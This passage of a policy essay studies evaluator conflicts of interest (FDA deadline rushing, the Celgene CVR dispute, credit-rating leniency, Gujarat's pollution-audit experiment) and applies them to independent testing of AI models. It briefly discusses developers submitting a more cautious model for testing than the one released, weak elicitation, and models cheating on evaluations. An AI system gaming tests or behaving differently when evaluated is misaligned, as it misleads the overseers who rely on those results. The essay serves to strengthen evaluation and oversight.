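The FDA's deadlines may still have been justified. Patients can die waiting for a good drug, and the researchers accept that faster reviews may have done more good than harm overall. The fees also paid for more reviewers, which should have improved decisions.

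### Rushing before the holidays

Evaluators may also rush when no money depends on the date. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals increase in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. They report that 18.64% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the 8.5% that an even spread over the year would give.

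Drugs approved in these surges were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The association was strongest for the drugs regulators had rushed most.

Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing". Regulators want to finish their work before a break or start the new year without a backlog, so they review the remaining drugs less carefully. Formal quotas and the end of the financial year do not explain the pattern; the US government's financial year, for example, ends in September.

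The same alternative explanation applies here, since regulators might leave the most complicated drugs until the end of the year. To test it, the researchers adjusted for the disease a drug treats, the size of its market and whether it had priority review, according to NRI Digital's *When deadlines turn deadly*. The surges at month-ends and before different countries' holidays also make it harder to attribute the pattern to a kind of drug that happens to arrive in December. But this study was not an experiment either, and reports of side effects do not prove that a drug caused them.

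The researchers propose two remedies. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or they could put some drugs approved during busy periods in a "holding tank" for another review before the final go-ahead. A holding tank could also work for AI tests that finish just before a launch, although the developer would have to accept a possible delay.

### The Celgene payment that expired

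When the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought its rival Celgene in 2019, it tied part of the price to fixed approval dates. For each Celgene share, it paid $50 in cash, one of its own shares and a contingent value right (CVR), a tradable claim to another $9. CVR holders would receive the $9 only if the FDA approved all three of Celgene's most promising drugs by their deadlines: 31 December 2020 for ozanimod and the cancer therapy liso-cel, and 31 March 2021 for ide-cel (Claims Journal, 2024). If all three approvals came in time, the company would owe CVR holders about $6.4 billion in total.

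The FDA approved the first drug in time, but it approved liso-cel, now sold as Breyanzi, on 5 February 2021, 36 days late. By then Bristol Myers had announced that the CVRs had expired. The delay saved the company an average of about $178 million a day.

UMB Bank, the trustee for the CVR holders, sued in June 2021. The contract required Bristol Myers to make "diligent efforts" to meet the deadlines, and UMB alleged that it had not. According to BioPharma Dive, the bank said that Bristol Myers had left necessary information out of its application, and that a major amendment to correct this had caused a delay of at least three months. It also said the company had prepared poorly for FDA inspections of two factories, where inspectors found problems that caused further delays. Similar cell therapies from other companies had passed review much faster.

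UMB argued that the contract gave Bristol Myers a "perverse economic incentive" to delay. The incentive was certainly large. If the company expected to earn $3 million a day from liso-cel (an invented figure), a 36-day delay would have cost it $108 million, far less than the $6.4 billion at stake. But the incentive is not evidence that the company acted on it. Liso-cel had already suffered setbacks under its two previous owners, and a company can make mistakes in an application even when it badly wants approval.

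Bristol Myers said the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed the FDA's inspection of a factory in Texas, according to GeneOnline's *Bristol-Myers Faces Lawsuit Claims Over Side-Stepping $6.4 Billion CVR Payment*. The pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020, so this plausibly explains some of the delay, but it does not address the complaints about the application or about the problems that inspectors found when they arrived.

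The private deadline does not seem to have hurried the FDA, which had no stake in the $6.4 billion and let the date pass. This is only one case, but it suggests that an evaluator can resist a deadline if its own income does not depend on meeting it.

### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has decided whether Bristol Myers deliberately delayed liso-cel. Investors who had bought CVRs sued for securities fraud, which requires evidence of intent. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed their case in 2023. He found no evidence that executives had sought to profit from delays and said even mismanagement would not amount to fraud, according to Business Insurance's *Bristol Myers wins dismissal of lawsuit over cancer drug delay* (2023). The investors amended their complaint and lost again, and an appeals court upheld that decision in May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout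 Suit on Appeal* (2025) reports.

UMB's case is easier to prove in principle because a company can break a promise to make diligent efforts without intending to cheat anyone. But much of the litigation has concerned whether UMB was entitled to sue. In December 2020, one of the largest CVR investors urged the others to replace the original trustee, which it said was affiliated with Bristol Myers. Investors with a majority of the CVRs agreed to appoint UMB, but most of them held their CVRs through a central depository and were not the registered owners. Furman dismissed the case for that reason in September 2024, more than three years after it began.

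On 13 August 2026, the Second Circuit appeals court revived the case, ruling in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026) that Bristol Myers had accepted UMB's appointment at the time and could not challenge it later. The case returned to Furman's court.

UMB had meanwhile filed a second suit, for $6.7 billion. In December 2025, Furman allowed some of its claims, including breach of contract, to proceed (Stempel, 2025). In late October 2026, UMB's page of notices to investors, *Holders of Contingent Value Rights*, listed no trial or settlement.

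Individual holders can do little to speed this up. In May 2026, Furman ruled that a former Celgene shareholder could not enforce the contract himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026). More than five years after the deadline, the holders still do not know whether they will receive anything.

In a similar dispute, the French drug company Sanofi agreed in 2019 to pay $315 million to settle claims that it had slowed work on a multiple sclerosis drug covered by a CVR. Like J&J after it bought Auris, Sanofi controlled much of the work needed to trigger the CVR payment it would owe.

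### All-or-nothing dates and gradual reductions

The Celgene contract could have reduced the payment gradually instead of cancelling it. If the $9 had fallen evenly to zero over the 360 days after the deadline, a 36-day delay would have cost holders 10%, leaving them with $8.10 per CVR. Bristol Myers would have saved $640 million instead of $6.4 billion.

This would have made a short delay much less profitable, but it would not have removed the incentive. The payment would have fallen by about $17.8 million a day, while the company would have lost only $3 million a day in profit on the invented figure above. It would therefore have gained from each further day of delay for almost a year. In general, if P is the full payment, D is the number of days over which it falls to zero and v is what the payer loses from each day without the product, the payer gains from delay when

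P / D > v.

Here D would have to be at least 2,133 days, nearly six years, to remove the incentive, and with a reduction that slow, the deadline would put little pressure on anyone. The 360-day version still has an advantage over a single cut-off date. A payer would have to delay for about a year to avoid the whole payment, which is harder to explain as bad luck than a delay of a few weeks.

A gradual reduction also helps when the developer is under pressure. In the earlier example of a $1 billion tranche, a one-in-four chance of finishing the full test late raised the developer's expected gain from rushing to $270 million. If a late test reduced the payment by 10% instead of cancelling it, the full test would bring in an expected $819 million and the rushed one $900 million, so the gain from rushing would fall to $81 million.

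This conclusion rests only on arithmetic, because neither the FDA studies nor the Celgene case compares the two kinds of deadline. A gradual reduction would also do little to prevent desk-clearing, since people may still hurry to finish before a holiday. But the FDA's experience suggests that a single cut-off date also weakens the incentive to finish late work. The agency approved far fewer drugs just after a deadline than just before it, probably in part because finishing a late review no longer helped it meet its target. If a payment falls gradually, the people doing the work still have a reason to finish a late test and are under less pressure to finish it badly the day before the deadline.

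## Loans whose interest rate depends on a credit rating

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, usually for a fee from that company. Under many bank loans, the company's interest rate rises automatically if the agency lowers its rating, so a downgrade costs the agency's own client money. This puts the agency in a more awkward position than the FDA, which gains nothing when a drug company's investors collect a milestone payment.

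These loans are the closest parallel that researchers have measured to an investment that depends on a safety test, because the contract between a company and its lender ties the interest rate to an evaluator's opinion. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2026) found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a company, and slower to do so, when the downgrade would raise its borrowing costs.

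### How the loans work

The study covers the two main agencies, S&P and Moody's. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D (default), and plus and minus signs divide most of them into smaller steps called notches. A rating of BBB- or better is "investment grade", and regulations limit some investors' holdings of lower-rated debt.

The agencies have long admitted that the issuer-pays arrangement creates conflicts of interest. In a 2003 letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Moody's named two: companies pay for the opinions, and they also supply some of the information behind them. Both agencies say a rating's consequences for a company do not influence the rating. But documents Herpfer and Maturana collected show that Moody's gave managers targets for both market share and the quality of ratings. In 2007, one manager wrote that the company mostly left managers to resolve the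 conflict between the two.

A loan of this kind contains a pricing grid, a table that sets the interest rate for each level of financial health. If the borrower weakens, the lender gets a higher rate without renegotiating. Some grids use accounting ratios, such as debt to earnings, and others use credit ratings. Ratings determined the rate in about a quarter of such loans in the late 1990s and in 56% of the loans in a later study, according to the American Accounting Association's *Role of credit agencies in determining firms’ interest costs on bank loans* (2018).

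The interest rate can change very little from one rating to the next. In February 2005 Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line at 13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above a benchmark rate if it was rated A+ or A, and 14 if it was rated A-. A fall from A to A- would therefore have cost Disney $225,000 a year if it had borrowed the full amount. The median downgrade in the study would have cost the borrower $520,000 a year. The rating agency receives none of this money, so if these sums affect its decisions, it is probably because it wants to keep the client happy.

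### Fewer and later downgrades

Herpfer and Maturana examined 1,988 loans to 510 companies, made between 2000 and 2016. For each quarter of each loan, they used the grid to work out how much the interest rate would rise if the company lost one notch. The average was 13.7 basis points, but a fifth of the time it was zero. They then estimated an equation of the form

chance of a downgrade = β × cost of a downgrade + controls,

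where β is the change in the chance of a downgrade when its cost rises. The controls include the identity of the company, its current rating, size, profits and debts, the terms of the loan and the state of the economy in that quarter.

On average, companies had a 2.57% chance of a downgrade each quarter. When the cost was one standard deviation higher (about 12 basis points), the chance was 0.67 percentage points (26%) lower. If these chances stayed constant over a five-year loan, the chance of at least one downgrade would be 32% instead of 41%.

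Among borrowers that the agencies eventually downgraded, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade was associated with a 155-day delay, though this estimate rests on only 247 observations. The agencies were also less likely to downgrade a company whose loan was about to mature, when a lower rating would have worsened the terms of its next loan. An AI developer about to raise money would have a similar reason to want its evaluator to delay a bad result.

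When two agencies rate the same company, the interest rate normally follows the better rating, so the agency with the lower rating can downgrade without costing the client anything. S&P showed no reluctance to downgrade when it had the lower rating. When its rating determined the interest rate, a one-standard-deviation increase in what a downgrade would cost the client cut the chance of an S&P downgrade by about 0.8 percentage points, roughly half the average chance. Moody's showed a similar but statistically weaker pattern. General sympathy for struggling clients would not explain why reluctance to downgrade depended on whether the agency's rating determined the interest rate.

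The effect was also stronger for clients likely to bring in more fees. In 2020, companies below investment grade accounted for 19% of Moody's corporate ratings but 36% of the revenue from those ratings. For these companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cost cut the chance of a downgrade by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the others. Agencies downgrade weak companies more often, which explains part of the gap. Relative to each group's average downgrade rate, the reductions were roughly 48% and 30%.

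### Could the agencies have been honest?

The same pattern could arise without any wrongdoing, because companies choose their loans. A finance director who expects good results has little to fear from a steep grid and may readily agree to one. The company would then have few downgrades because it actually did well.

To address this, Herpfer and Maturana compared each loan with itself at different times. The parties fix the grid when they sign, but the cost of losing the next notch changes as the company's rating moves. The effect was larger, at 1.43 points, though the 95% range was wide (0.2 to 2.7). These comparisons could still be skewed, because the cost changes only when the rating does, and a company that has just lost one notch may be unlikely to lose another soon. The effect remained when the researchers excluded loans with recent downgrades, and when they dropped the first two years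 of each loan, the period when managers' private knowledge should matter most.

Loans with grids based on accounting ratios provide another check, because a downgrade does not change their interest rate. Borrowers whose loans had steeper grids of this kind were downgraded more often, perhaps because lenders insist on steeper grids for riskier borrowers.

| Loans compared | Change in the quarterly chance of a downgrade when its cost is one standard deviation higher |
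|---|---|
| All rating-based loans | −0.67 points |
| The same loan at different times | −1.43 points |
| All loans, without their first two years | −0.59 points |
| S&P's rating decides the interest rate | −0.82 points |
| S&P's rating does not decide it | +0.38 points (could be chance) |
| Loans with grids based on accounting ratios | +0.82 points |

Borrowers might also have hidden bad news from the rating agencies, which do not audit the figures they receive. A company whose loan rate rises sharply after a downgrade has the most to lose from disclosing its problems. If it hid them, even an honest agency could miss problems that would have justified a downgrade.

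The fall in commodity prices in 2014 and 2015 offered a way to test whether hidden information explained the missing downgrades. A leading price index halved, and oil, gas and mining companies were visibly in trouble. If hidden information were the explanation, the cost of a downgrade should have mattered less for these companies during the slump. Instead it mattered much more, by an additional four to six points per standard deviation, because the agencies concentrated their downgrades on companies that would lose little. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the sample contains only 16 such downgrades in this period. Companies could also still have concealed how well they had insured themselves against falling prices.

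A more sympathetic explanation is that agencies hold back because a downgrade can itself damage a company, though Herpfer and Maturana's findings count against it. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research on companies whose ratings fell further because their government had lost its own high rating. Their investment fell more than that of similar companies, and their borrowing costs rose more. An agency that foresaw such damage might wait until it was sure before downgrading. Its downgrades of companies with steep grids should then have been more reliable, with fewer later reversals, but Herpfer and Maturana found no such difference.

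These tests show that the agencies held back, but not how inaccurate the ratings became. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default by a standard estimate, but the difference was tiny and was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the test.

### Banks, later buyers and the government

Banks charged a higher initial rate on loans with steeper grids, even though these loans promised them more compensation if the borrower weakened. The initial rate rose by about four basis points for each standard deviation of steepness, on an average margin of 116. Herpfer and Maturana infer that the banks knew the rating agencies would be reluctant to trigger the rate increases. The banks may also have seen risks that the study could not measure, although it compared loans to the same company.

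Banks sell some of their loans to investment funds, which usually know less about the borrower. Loans with costly downgrades at first traded at a discount of about 1.3% to other loans, but the discount began to shrink about a year after the bank made the loan and later disappeared. Banks were also more likely to sell these loans and sold them sooner. Resale prices were available for only 75 loans, so this part of the study is suggestive at best. If it is right, the banks had little reason to challenge lenient ratings, because they could charge extra for the bias and then sell the loan. An early investor in an AI company might also have little reason to object to a weak safety test if it could sell its shares soon after the company passed.

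Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the cost of a downgrade influenced ratings less after S&P paid $1.375 billion in February 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings of mortgage-related securities before the financial crisis. S&P had also promised to improve. But the estimate is imprecise enough that the effect could have shrunk by as much as two-thirds. The data end in December 2016, before Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017 and made a similar promise.

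Corporate ratings as a whole may have improved. deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that they became better at separating companies that would default from those that would not, and that other measures of quality improved or stayed the same. An agency can become more accurate on average and still favour clients whose loan rates change sharply with their rating.

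### When reputation restrains an agency

Rating agencies argue that being lenient would lose them business because nobody would pay for a rating that investors did not trust. Before it rates companies, Moody's adjusts their reported figures, for example to include debts that do not appear on the balance sheet, and makes allowances for less measurable factors. Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, found that these adjustments were more favourable to companies with rating-based loans than to others, including when companies had suffered an economic shock.

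The favouritism was weaker where the agency had more reputation to lose. This was true near important rating boundaries, such as the edge of investment grade, where a mistake affects many investors. It was also true when Fitch, the third large agency, rated the same company, because investors could compare the ratings.

Neither restraint is dependable. Herpfer and Maturana found no significant weakening of the effect at BBB-, the last notch of investment grade, and their estimate pointed slightly the other way. They also cite *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), in which Becker and Milbourn found that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings. A second agency lets investors compare ratings but also gives a dissatisfied client an alternative. In AI, a second evaluator would therefore be more useful if the investor or a regulator chose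 it than if the developer could use it to replace the first.

An agency's reputation also depends on whether its mistakes come to light. According to *Do Rating Agencies Behave Defensively for Higher Risk Issuers?*, agencies' judgements became more accurate as a company's risk of default increased, and the agencies assigned better educated and more experienced analysts to the riskiest companies. The paper's explanation is that a failed rating is more likely to embarrass the agency when the company is likely to default. This seems to conflict with Herpfer and Maturana's finding that the agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade profitable clients below investment grade, but an agency could analyse a risky company carefully and still postpone an expensive downgrade.

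A simple condition shows why exposure matters so much. An evaluator that cared only about money would remain strict if

q × L > F,

where F is what the client's goodwill is worth, L is what the evaluator would lose if people discovered its leniency, and q is the chance of that discovery. Suppose F is $2 million and L is $100 million (both invented). Strictness pays if the chance of discovery is above 2%. If it is only one in a thousand, L would have to exceed $2 billion, which may be more than the evaluator's whole business is worth. Herpfer and Maturana cite more elaborate models in which reputation also fails to prevent inflated ratings.

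Some ratings are private, so fewer people can notice when they are too generous. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied American life insurers after a 2021 reform linked their capital requirements more closely to ratings. The insurers most affected moved towards privately rated bonds. These bonds had inflated ratings compared with other bonds from the same issuer, and they paid higher yields than other bonds with the same rating, which suggests they were riskier. The insurers wanted high ratings for regulatory reasons, so secrecy may not have caused the inflation. Still, if an AI developer showed a safety report only to its investor, the evaluator would have much less reason to fear public embarrassment.

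### Borrowers who improve their figures

Pressure can distort a rating even if the agency resists it, because the borrower supplies much of the evidence. Xia Zhang of the University of Washington, Tacoma, studied 581 companies between 1994 and 2011. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the research, those with rating-based loans were more likely to obtain better ratings by managing their reported cash flow and accruals, which are income and costs recorded before cash changes hands. For example, a company might collect payments early, pay suppliers late, or record ordinary running costs as investments.

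Companies can also manage their reported earnings when they know a rating decision is close. *Do Firms Manage Earnings to Influence Credit Ratings?* examined companies on negative credit watch, a notice that an agency may soon downgrade them. It found that these companies reported unusually high accruals during the watch, and even higher ones when they had stronger reasons to avoid a downgrade.

Researchers identify this behaviour by comparing a company's figures with what a statistical model predicts, so some of what they count may be ordinary business. But the behaviour seems to mislead rating agencies. In *Cash Flow Management and Bond Rating Quality*, Khurana, Pereira and Zhang (2013) found that when companies managed their cash flow, ratings predicted defaults less well and agencies missed more defaults.

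Zhang also found that the manipulation was less effective when a better rating would save the borrower a lot of interest, probably because the agencies checked more carefully. So a large incentive can make an evaluator more suspicious of the client's evidence, although Herpfer and Maturana's results suggest it also makes the evaluator more reluctant to act. An AI investor could encourage that suspicion by telling the evaluator how much money depends on the test. The evaluator would also need enough access to the model to check the developer's evidence.

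### How far the results apply to AI

AI evaluators' work differs from credit rating in several ways, so the 26% figure is not a forecast for them. Most of the differences suggest that they would face more pressure than credit rating agencies do.

Rating agencies follow a company for years, so they can put off a downgrade for a few months without publishing anything new. An AI evaluator with ten business days before a launch has less room to delay quietly, which makes this form of bias less likely. But frequent ratings make bias easier to detect. Herpfer and Maturana had 22,760 quarterly observations with which to detect an effect of less than one percentage point, while the Belfer Center's researchers found only 449 AI evaluation reports in more than three years. So an AI evaluator could be slightly lenient for a long time before anyone could show it statistically.

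Companies default often enough for researchers to check credit ratings against later defaults. Severe AI harms are too rare to expose a weak safety test this way, which is also a problem for insurers. An evaluator therefore has less to fear from being wrong. Reputation should be a stronger check on evaluators for common failures, such as safeguards that users can easily bypass, because these often come to light soon after release.

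S&P's ratings seem to have favoured its clients, even though it has thousands and could afford to lose almost any one of them. A commercial AI tester would be under more pressure because there are few developers. If it had four large clients, it could lose a quarter of its revenue by offending one. The pressure would be weaker if few other evaluators had the necessary expertise, because a developer might then struggle to replace a strict one.

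A downgrade typically cost a borrower about half a million dollars a year, while a failed safety milestone could cost an AI developer billions. The larger sum gives the developer more reason to press the evaluator, but it would also attract more scrutiny from journalists and regulators. Multiplying the 26% effect by the difference in money would be meaningless, partly because a probability cannot fall below zero.

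Rating agencies also face more official supervision than AI evaluators. The SEC examines the agencies every year and must publish its main findings, how they responded to serious deficiencies and whether they have acted on earlier recommendations (SEC (2025)). The latest report listed in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* is from April 2026. AI evaluators have no comparable public examinations, so their leniency is more likely to go unnoticed.

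Like Disney's grid, an AI contract could divide a payment into several small steps, based on the seriousness of the findings, instead of making all of it depend on a single pass. An evaluator would then be under less pressure to avoid any one unfavourable finding. But more findings would affect the payment, and the rating evidence suggests that even fairly small costs can influence an evaluator.

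Making investors pay for the evaluation might not solve the problem either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. These upgrades can help investors earn more without holding the extra capital that regulators require for riskier bonds. Similarly, an investor that wants an AI developer to meet a milestone could prefer a lenient evaluator. Unlike an experiment with pollution auditors, none of these studies randomly changed how the evaluator was paid.

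## The Gujarat experiment: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists worked with the pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors at a random half of 473 industrial plants. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and that the plants then polluted less.

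### An audit that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by one of the study's funders. The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons to sample waste water and boiler gases. Their report went to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

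Each plant chose and paid its audit firm, but the scheme included safeguards against this conflict of interest. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and the board could void its reports on other plants.

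Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Audit prices were further evidence. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors could make money only by skipping measurements. The threat of decertification did little to stop them, because hardly anyone checked their work.

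### Four changes for half the plants

The researchers put 233 plants under the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned each plant in the first group an auditor, which it had to use. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

Staff from engineering colleges then did backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' visits, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the probability of a backcheck but not which visits the colleges would check. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they were not competing with the auditors for these clients.

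In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the backcheck readings for that pollutant. They averaged these differences for water and for air, then took the mean of the two averages. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Pollution varies from day to day, so even a careful auditor's reading would often differ from the backcheck. But honest errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out in an average, while a habit of reporting low does not.

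### Fewer false passes, and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The discrepancy was especially large for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but in the backchecks 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

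Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. If plants had been aiming for that level to save money on pollution control, both would have clustered there. Auditors even seem to have reported readings just below the limit for some very clean plants, presumably because inventing a plausible number was cheaper than taking a sample.

The table covers all the pollutants. The figures for the new system are calculated from the published estimates.

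| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Backchecks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

About 29% of readings under the old system were therefore false passes, and the new system removed roughly four-fifths of them. Some misreporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

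In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms, and screening firms for integrity would probably have achieved much less than changing their incentives.

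When the researchers measured the plants' pollution about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised the estimate, which dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

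The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The board's penalties probably explain this. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50% over a limit, these made up less than 10% of actions, so an honest report put those plants at little risk of either.

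Accurate audits thus changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to be expensive. AI evaluations rarely lead to binding government action, so tying a payment to a safety test could give its results a consequence they would usually lack. But a test tied to a payment would need the protections used in Gujarat more than an ordinary evaluation does.

The researchers also ran a parallel trial that raised government inspections from about two to four per plant each year, according to their report to the funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Plants given the extra inspections received more citations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations, so the extra inspections may still have helped a little.

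### Which change did the work

The experiment tested the changes as a package, because the sample was too small to try each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would have been weak alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the backchecks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the work would still skip measurements. And a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. This reasoning is convincing, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much of the benefit would be lost by leaving one part out.

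There is some separate evidence on accuracy pay. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. But every auditor under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so none of them could serve as a comparison group. The researchers also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how they would measure accuracy, and knowing this may have made auditors more careful even without the money.

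The evidence on backchecks is weaker still. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately when a college had recently checked one of their plants, which suggests that they feared another check. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and backcheckers might eventually collude.

An Indian policy blog, gulzar05 (2015), objected that the old system was too poor a standard of comparison. It added that independent, randomly assigned auditors were already common in some Indian states for small engineering works such as school buildings. Duflo and colleagues, by contrast, knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor. The finding still holds, but the poor baseline affects what others can expect from the same reform. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently took few measurements or none, so they had a lot of room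 to improve. An AI evaluator that already does careful work could not improve as much.

### What Gujarat adopted

Gujarat introduced a new audit system in 2015. The pollution board had approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which took three more years. J-PAL, the research centre that ran the study, explains in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. The board was still using random assignment for 2020–21, according to an order summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

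Gujarat did not keep the backchecks, although J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* had announced that auditors would "have their work double-checked for accuracy". 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the others for later. 3ie thought the reason might be a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Backchecks cost money every year and embarrass people, while random assignment costs little once the software exists.

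Later evidence on audit quality is discouraging but limited. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 review of air pollution in Gujarat, describes air readings in these reports that did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong because the auditors had not converted units. The reports were also not public.

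CAG's findings show that an auditor can be free of its client's influence and still do poor work if nobody checks it. They do not show that random assignment failed, because CAG did not compare randomly assigned auditors with ones chosen by plants, and careless arithmetic is different from deliberate leniency.

Other states were slower to act. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued a circular under which it would choose auditors at random for medium-risk plants, but 3ie reported that Odisha had not changed its system by 2019.

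India's Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), now require random assignment nationally but leave audit fees to later guidelines. They require a central agency to monitor auditors' performance but don't list backchecks among its duties. They also mention audits that a company itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could damage auditors' credibility. In March 2026, the government chose the National Productivity Council to run the scheme, and the council later said on its website that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

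### Assigning and paying AI evaluators

Random assignment works because a client that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward leniency with more business. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and they specialise, so a random draw might send a biological weapons test to cybersecurity experts. A regulator could instead pick the most suitable evaluator and get much of the same benefit, provided the developer had no veto.

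Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would suit AI work such as METR's long study inside Anthropic. A developer that could not end a three-year assignment early would have less power over its evaluator. But even if an outsider chose the evaluator, its staff could still befriend the developer's employees or hope for a job there.

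Assigning an evaluator to an AI developer would not guarantee the evaluator access either. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure, although about 30% of plants in the study submitted none in a given year. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could limit it to a few days with an early version of the model. Whoever assigns the evaluator would also have to set the minimum time, tools and information that the developer must provide.

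A central pool of fees would make the most difference to commercial testers that depend on developers for income. METR already refuses developers' money, so guaranteed access matters more to it. Developers could still fund the pool, as plants do in Gujarat today, as long as a developer cannot pay more for a favourable report or less for a critical one.

The fee is harder to set for AI evaluations. The researchers could estimate the price of a pollution sample, but a search for dangerous abilities has no clear end point, and a flat fee rewards the evaluator for stopping early. Suppose the fee is $500,000, a thorough evaluation costs $400,000 and a superficial one costs $50,000 (all invented figures). The superficial evaluation would earn the evaluator an extra $350,000. If a backcheck had a 20% chance of exposing it, thorough work would be more profitable on average only if getting caught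 cost the evaluator more than $1.75 million. Paying for the hours and computing power actually used would reduce this temptation, but it would encourage unnecessary work.

### Backchecks without a true value

Backchecks are harder to use in AI partly because there are so few evaluations. An audit team in Gujarat could make 45 visits a year. If it invented the readings on ten of them, and each visit had a 20% chance of being backchecked, it had an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every backcheck. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that did four poor evaluations in a year would have a 41% chance of escaping. Reducing this to 10% would require backchecking about 44% of its evaluations.

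Each check would also take far longer, since repeating a full AI evaluation could take weeks, while taking an air sample at a plant typically takes 30 to 45 minutes. A second evaluator could instead rescore a random selection of the first one's saved transcripts. This would expose invented or generous scores but not weak elicitation, because the transcripts do not show what the model would have done with better prompts. To detect weak elicitation, the second evaluator would have to rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model, using its own methods.

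It could also test the publicly sold version without needing the developer's permission. Plants in Gujarat knew when auditors were coming and could have run their pollution-control equipment just for the visit. An AI developer could submit a more cautious version for testing than the one it releases. An unannounced test after release might reveal the difference, though an investor may already have paid by then.

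Two honest evaluators can also reach very different results if they score cheating differently, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A backcheck would therefore need a scoring rule fixed in advance, and it could show whether the first evaluator had followed that rule but not whether the rule was good.

Backchecks can expose a missed danger even without an agreed true value, but they cannot confirm that a model is safe. If the first evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out a certain attack and the second gets it to do so without cheating, the first was wrong. A second failure would prove much less, because both evaluators may have missed the same method.

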